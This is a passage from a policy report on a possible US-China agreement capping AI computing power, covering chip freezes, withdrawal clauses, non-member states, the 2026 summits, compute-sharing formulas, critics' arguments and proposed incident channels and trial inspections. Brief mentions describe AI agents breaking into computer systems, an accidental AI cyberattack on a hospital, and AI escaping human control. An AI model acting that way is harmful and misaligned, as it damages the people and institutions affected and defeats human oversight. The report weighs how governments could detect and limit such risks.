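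The simpler remedy is to build fewer chips. Forethought leans toward freezing the construction of data centers and chip factories and letting capability rise slowly through better algorithms. Kokotajlo called this a "very reasonable alternative" but gave reasons for preferring more chips. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and existing safety methods may not work on new kinds of AI. Extra computing power would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods. Better algorithms would also leak to secret projects, although Forethought thinks developers could reduce this by favoring methods that work only on very large clusters.

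Forethought argues persuasively that governments should begin with a freeze on chips. They can allow more chips later if verification and shutdown devices prove reliable, whereas if they began with rapid construction, they would have to destroy valuable property to change course. A freeze also keeps down the cost of destruction, so the threat of it would remain more believable.

### Collapse or covert projects

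One Plan A author argues that the deal breaking down is a greater and more neglected risk than a covert project. Plan A estimates a 50% chance that the deal collapses or seriously weakens within ten years, which the author compares with a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the permitted ones or is clearly about to. The author thinks a covert project would lead to a slightly worse outcome on average, but that outcome would have to be 2.5 times as bad for the two risks to be equal (this report's calculation).

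The size of the two threats supports this ranking. A colleague's median estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. Of the 40 million H100-equivalents in the world today, that would be 200,000, which would take about 145 days to reach 10^27 FLOP (own arithmetic). A collapse would free all the declared chips at once. It could also happen for many reasons unrelated to cheating, such as a war over Taiwan or a new president who dislikes the deal.

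The figures are guesses, though, and they don't measure quite the same thing. "Seriously weakens" could include a deal that loses some inspections but still prevents large training runs. The two risks are connected, since a suspected secret project is one of the most likely reasons a government would leave. Kokotajlo's group has run roughly 100 war games, and three or four ended with an international shutdown while the United States, China or both kept a small covert project going.

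The ranking also depends on the plan. Under Plan A, the permitted projects keep advancing, so regulators can let them move just fast enough to stay ahead of a secret one. Under a halt like MIRI's, the permitted projects stop advancing, and a hidden cluster that would be harmless after two years might catch up after twenty. Negotiators of a paced agreement should therefore put at least as much work into preparing for its possible collapse as into finding hidden chips. For a halt of several decades, finding hidden chips matters more than these estimates suggest.

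### Terms of withdrawal

Arms treaties usually let a party leave if it gives notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and New START set the notice period at three months, and the US-Russian treaty on intermediate-range missiles set it at six. A notice period is useful only if the departing party stays bound during it. North Korea showed how a state can get around the notice requirement. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended the decision a day before it took effect, and declared in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

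An AI agreement should make the notice period longer than the breakout time and rule out such banked notice. Inspections, power meters and limits on training would continue until the notice period ended. Releasing chips from monitoring in stages could add further delay. If a country with one million H100s could free only 100,000 of them each month, it would need about 117 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, instead of 29. Six months' notice would bring the total to almost 300 days (own arithmetic).

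Countries that leave might also have to give up some benefits. A member could agree in advance to return or disable any chips it received through membership, and suppliers could stop delivering new chips and spare parts on the day it gave notice. The remaining members could promise to keep their own limits as long as the departing country stayed below a stated level, which would give both sides a reason not to race immediately. Russia similarly promised to respect New START's main limits after suspending the treaty.

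None of these clauses would physically stop a government that expelled the inspectors. License codes held by its rival might stop it, if they worked, and chips stored in a third country would be harder for it to retrieve. Even without these measures, an exit clause has some value because it helps the rival tell whether a government wants to renegotiate or race. Expelling inspectors on the first day would be a clear warning, whereas following the exit procedure would give the two governments time to talk.

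### States outside the agreement

A third country could train a prohibited model without violating anything, because it never accepted the limit. About 18% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is outside the United States and China. If that share holds for today's total, it comes to about 7 million H100-equivalents, enough for seven clusters that could each perform 10^27 FLOP in a month (own arithmetic). Many of these chips belong to American cloud companies or are spread over dozens of countries, so no single third country controls close to the total. However, an export ban would not affect chips that have already been delivered.

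Scher and colleagues would begin by offering countries the benefits of membership, and expect nearly all to join once the two largest AI powers have done so. The coalition would impose export controls and economic sanctions on countries that refuse, and could also bar their companies from renting computing power in member countries. Scher and colleagues think the coalition could suppress any AI development that still posed a threat.

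This is plausible for a country that depends on imported chips and has no powerful allies. It is much less plausible for Russia, France, Britain or India, because they have nuclear weapons and bombing or sabotaging them would carry grave risk. Friedman adds that chip suppliers and host countries would bargain for exemptions, technology and security guarantees. A country such as Mongolia that hosted foreign data centers would gain the power to shut them down itself.

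Using force would also be hard to justify legally. The UN Charter allows it only in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, and a large training run in a country that has threatened nobody would be a weak case for self-defense. The Security Council could instead make some limits binding on every state, as it did in 2004 when it ordered all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands. Washington and Beijing could propose such a resolution together, but Russia, France or Britain could veto it. Those three would probably demand real influence over the agreement in return for not doing so.

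## Getting Washington and Beijing to agree

Other countries' objections will matter only if Washington and Beijing want a compute agreement themselves. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed on a dialogue, a channel for reporting AI incidents and the principle that humans should stay in control, but not on any limit on computing power.

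### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The only earlier official talks on AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Washington sent technical experts and Beijing political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion turned to politics and trade. Later that year, Presidents Xi and Biden both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

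Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the talks. China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that the two presidents had agreed to an AI dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its purpose more narrowly, as keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors. Both governments also claimed to have achieved "strategic stability", but Liu compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) and found that they meant different things by the term.

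In early September, the US and China were preparing their first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office (Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). The two teams ended up discussing AI during trade consultations (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). After a later summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general.) Both governments confirmed the channel (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

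When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi said the two countries should work together against AI risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favored at least some minimum limits. Asked what the minimum would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

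The understanding on military AI comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The US broadcaster VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Secondhand reports sometimes add to Bessent's account. Udinmwen, for example, writes that the agreement "introduces shared safeguards", which neither government has explained.

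It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue held its November session. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. News accounts of the meeting describe the presidents' conversation but no separate technical session. The participants listed in UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* are ministers, party officials, White House staff and an ambassador. The presidents' next chance to discuss AI should be the G20 summit in Miami in December.

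### Chip controls during the talks

The United States kept tightening its chip controls during the talks. On November 16, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips. Chinese companies that could not buy these chips had been able to rent them in other countries. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House says Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand.

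Under the new rule, overseas data centers that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify their end users. Sellers need additional licenses to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Senators are considering other bills that would track chips and give Congress a say over licenses.

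The most advanced American chip China can still buy under license is Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's newest products. Bessent said China has ordered few of them because it is trying to develop its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump wants to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but concedes that China would then make its own.

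The November rule could help a shared cap because data center operators abroad will have to find out who uses their chips, and a joint registry would need the same information. But the rule also makes a cap harder to negotiate. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and Bessent's Treasury also leads the AI talks. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule, and they are unlikely to treat safety talks and chip controls as separate matters when the same American department handles both.

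### What each side wants

The United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and its best models are about eight months ahead, by the Institute for Progress's estimate. At the Shenzhen summit Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" of the technology, and afterwards he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". An American president who thinks this will be reluctant to sign anything that lets China catch up. In September Bessent ruled out a pause, saying China would not join one.

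The administration has been less hostile to domestic regulation. The Center for American Progress paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes a secret system that amounts to licensing frontier models. In June the government's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of another. Washington has therefore already accepted that some models need official approval, but giving China a say in those decisions would be a much larger step.

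Some designs would also conflict with Trump's other commitments. Plan A would have American companies build data centers in Mongolia, but on November 20 he said he would not allow them to build data centers abroad.

Beijing's main complaint is that American controls hold back China's AI industry. It is also wary of arms control that would leave it permanently behind. After the Shenzhen summit, Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) dismissed three-way nuclear negotiations as neither fair nor realistic, because China's arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Chinese negotiators could make the same argument about chips. In the same article, the trade scholar Cui Fan says the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping a technological advantage.

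China still has reasons to want limits. In November the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* warned of AI systems escaping human control. The Center for American Progress argues that the party's strongest motive is its own survival, since a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. Chinese leaders probably trust themselves to control their own companies, so they worry about an American company releasing a dangerous model too soon. A cap that bound OpenAI and Anthropic would give Beijing some protection that it can't get by regulating Chinese companies.

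Before the September talks, China Central Television published two principles that many observers took as Beijing's conditions. The first was that negotiators should distinguish genuine security threats from competition, and the second was that Washington should first prove that its rules bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already mostly meets the second condition, and points to investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general and an Illinois law that will require outside audits from 2028. That view seems optimistic, since a Chinese negotiator could fairly ask for a federal rule that is already in force.

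### Dividing the computing power

To limit each country's total capacity, the United States and China would have to agree on how much each may have. If the world has about 40 million H100-equivalents, 18% of them are in other countries, and the US-to-China ratio is ten to one, then the United States has about 30 million and China about 3 million (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's regional shares imply a ratio nearer seven to one, but the two countries would face much the same choices.

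| Rule | United States | China | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceilings of 10 million | Gives up 20 million | May add 7 million | China |
| Equal ceilings of 30 million | Stops growing | May add 27 million | China on paper, the United States for some years |
| Freeze at the present ratio | Keeps 30 million | Keeps 3 million | The United States |
| Convergence over ten years | Keeps 30 million | Grows 26% a year to 30 million | The United States early on, China later |

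Equal ceilings are easy to defend in principle, but a low one would require American companies to shut down or destroy two thirds of their chips. After Shenzhen, Trump said it is hard for a country with 4,000 nuclear weapons to agree to give up half of them. Chips would be even harder to give up because companies earn money from them every day.

A ceiling of 30 million avoids that loss, but China would have trouble using its allowance. At Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents, adding 27 million would take about 31 years. If Huawei reached 15 million a year, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range for 2030, the same addition would take less than two years (own arithmetic). How much this rule favors China depends on its chip industry and on whether American export controls continue.

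A freeze at the present ratio would be the easiest option for Washington to accept and the hardest for Beijing. If both countries were allowed to expand their stocks at the same rate, the gap between them would widen from 27 million to 54 million once each stock had doubled (own arithmetic). The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a discouraging precedent. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. Negotiating a freeze would also give both sides a reason to buy as many chips as possible before the counting date.

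Gradual convergence offers each government something. In the table's example, China would add about 780,000 H100-equivalents in the first year, slightly less than Huawei made in 2026, so Washington would not have to sell it any chips at first. After five years, China would have 9.5 million and the American advantage would have shrunk to about three to one (own arithmetic). Plan A's scenario is close to this approach, since its 2040 shares give the United States 1.75 times as much computing power as China.

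Each side has to worry about the other leaving at a convenient moment. If the deal collapsed after five years, Washington would have given up much of its relative lead for only five years of restraint. Beijing would worry more about the early years, when it would still be far behind and the United States would lose little by leaving. The treaty could let China's ceiling rise each year only after inspectors had completed that year's visits. This would reward compliance but would also tempt Washington to find fault with the inspections.

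A training cap avoids most of this bargaining because the same number can apply to both countries. One million H100s can reach even 10^27 FLOP in about a month, and China has about three times that many. Both countries could therefore train the largest legal model, and the United States would use its other chips to serve more customers and run more agents. To keep those chips out of AI research, the parties could also limit each country's research to, say, one million H100-equivalents, which is about 3% of American capacity and a third of China's (own arithmetic).

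Equal limits on training and research, with no agreed ratio for other chips, look like the most promising compromise. Washington would keep its commercial advantage, and Beijing would not have to sign an agreement making it permanently second. But inspectors would have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers, which is one of their hardest tasks. China would also remain vulnerable if the United States suddenly withdrew.

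### The case against negotiating limits

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that AI is unsuited to arms control. Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, contrast missiles, which inspectors can count and treaties can cap, with AI, which is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design a protein on the same day, with no change in an inventory of equipment. They conclude that nobody can inspect or cap what matters, which they list as chip time, model parameters, talent and electricity.

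Their other main argument is that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would decide whether Chinese companies had to obey it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other countries knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet record on nuclear agreements. A treaty could also stop the honest side from learning about the technology while a cheater kept learning. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and skilled people, which would not require China's consent.

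The argument about compliance is the better of the two. American employees can go to the press, Congress or a court with much less fear than Chinese employees can, so a secret project would be harder to hide in the United States. Whistleblower programs alone would not make up for this difference, so a treaty would need inspections that do.

The argument about counting is less convincing. A training cap limits the size of a run whatever its purpose, so inspectors don't need to know what the model is for. Chip time, which Dodge and Hochberg say nobody can inspect, is also one of the easier things on their list to measure. Their own policy depends on tracking chips too, and they document how badly current controls leak. They cite estimates that the American hold over key inputs will last five to ten years, which could just as well be a reason to negotiate while it lasts. Denying chips to China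 also wouldn't have prevented the July break-ins, because the agents belonged to an American company.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire accepts that the two countries share some dangers and will eventually need to cooperate, but he believes Beijing won't negotiate seriously while it thinks it can catch up. He worked on Russian arms control in Trump's first term and on AI and China under Biden. He writes that Chinese diplomats used the 2024 talks to complain about chip controls. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. China has had no experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened Washington and Moscow into signing a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests nine months later.

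McGuire therefore wants to limit dialogue to safety and apply "maximum pressure". Closing the gaps in export controls could widen the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24. Beijing would then see American AI as a threat to its security and might accept limits on itself in return for modest limits on the United States.

Dodge and Hochberg say that China strongly wants AI arms control because it would slow the leading country, whereas McGuire says that China distrusts arms control altogether. Beijing may like general rules that restrain American companies but dislike verified limits on its own. If so, its public support for AI governance is weak evidence that it would accept a cap.

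The last step of McGuire's plan is weak because a wider lead would give Washington less reason to bargain, even as it gave Beijing more. An administration two years ahead might well decide that it no longer needed a deal. There may also be too little time, because new export controls take effect gradually and the Institute for Progress reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028.

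MacCarthy and Schonander want an even more modest dialogue. Experts from both governments would exchange methods for testing and controlling models, without trading concessions. The agenda would exclude export controls, open models and access to American systems. Their example is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each country adopted a rule it already considered sensible for its own reasons.

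Such an exchange could begin at once and would give away little. It suits problems that each country can solve separately, such as testing a model for hacking ability. It can't produce a compute cap, because the main reason neither country slows down is that the other might not. Bessent raised this objection to a pause, and only a commitment from both sides would address it.

### The case for talks on pacing

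The Institute for Progress counted more than 1,300 AI company employees who had signed "Pacing the Frontier," a statement that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The statement rests on three claims, which the institute examined separately: that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should build the option to slow it down.

The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months, and the research organization METR projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But as of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests had shown no speedup in overall progress. The institute found the other two claims harder to measure and thought they justified preparation rather than an immediate slowdown.

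Its version of pacing is conditional. Governments would specify in advance which automated research is dangerous and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, governments would have to give it reasons to move people and chips to customer services, new applications or safety work. Two governments that disagree about how fast AI will advance could both accept this rule, because a government that expects slow progress would expect no company to cross the threshold.

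The Center for American Progress argues that diplomacy doesn't require the two countries to trust each other, as long as both understand that losing control of AI would hurt them. It proposed five outcomes for the September talks: an emergency channel, a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a promise to publish research on alignment and control, and a joint statement by the presidents.

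The governments have created the channel and scheduled further talks, but have not announced a shared definition or a working group on pacing. The promise to publish safety research deserves more attention. The Center for American Progress points out that Washington could benefit even if Beijing did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers might use the published methods to make their own models safer. This holds for many safety methods, but some also make models more capable, so officials would have to decide which to withhold.

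None of this shows that Beijing would accept a cap. According to VOA, McGuire told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the current relationship allows. Still, supporters need only show that Washington would lose little by testing China's willingness, and they seem right about that. If China refuses even a small reciprocal inspection, Washington will have learned something useful without giving up any chips.

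### First steps

The incident channel is the natural place to start because both governments have already agreed to it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country first needs a law or rule requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments then have to agree on when to notify each other. Triolo suggests they do so when an AI agent breaks into systems in either country, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

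A workable rule might give companies 24 hours to tell their own government, which would then have another 48 hours to tell the other side (this report's own illustration). Reports could leave out the model's design and the company's name at first. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum that draws on the two militaries' consultations about safety at sea. They find that such forums last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit.

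The two governments should agree on shared definitions next. Experts from the two countries discussed risk tiers and the meaning of "loss of control" at an unofficial meeting in Dubai in November 2025, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). The official dialogue could take up that work. For a compute agreement, it would also need to settle what counts as a training run, how to convert between number formats and how to compare Huawei chips with Nvidia chips. Answering these technical questions together would suit two governments that distrust each other, because it would reveal few secrets.

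At the same time, engineers could build a data center for testing verification. The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry that would build shared test equipment and then a fully verifiable data center. It cites a RAND estimate that a similar project, a highly secure site for running models, would cost $37 million to $50 million for a small version and $277 million to $345 million for a large one. Even the large version would cost little for this industry. The institute proposes an American site, but Beijing would have no reason to trust equipment it had never examined, so each country could build its own and invite the other's engineers to attack it.

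Trial inspections could begin there and then move to one ordinary commercial site in each country. The organizers should start some forbidden training runs without telling the inspectors when. If the inspectors caught all 20 such runs, the governments could be 95% confident that the methods catch at least 86% of similar violations (own arithmetic). That result would be encouraging for a high training cap, but it would not show that the methods work against a government trying hard to defeat them.

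If the trials went well, the governments could adopt parts of MIRI's draft treaty in stages. They might exchange lists of chips at their largest sites every 90 days, extend the lists to smaller clusters, and place those clusters in monitored facilities before any cap took effect. They could start with a high cap, since its violations are easier to detect, and lower it as inspections improved. They could also use the Institute for Progress's conditional approach to specify in advance which test results or incidents would move them to the next stage.

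Taking these steps one at a time could take too long. If the incident rules, definitions, test sites and trial inspections each took six months, the inspections would end in December 2028, around the time Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated. Most of the work can overlap, so the two governments could have results from their first inspections by the end of 2027.
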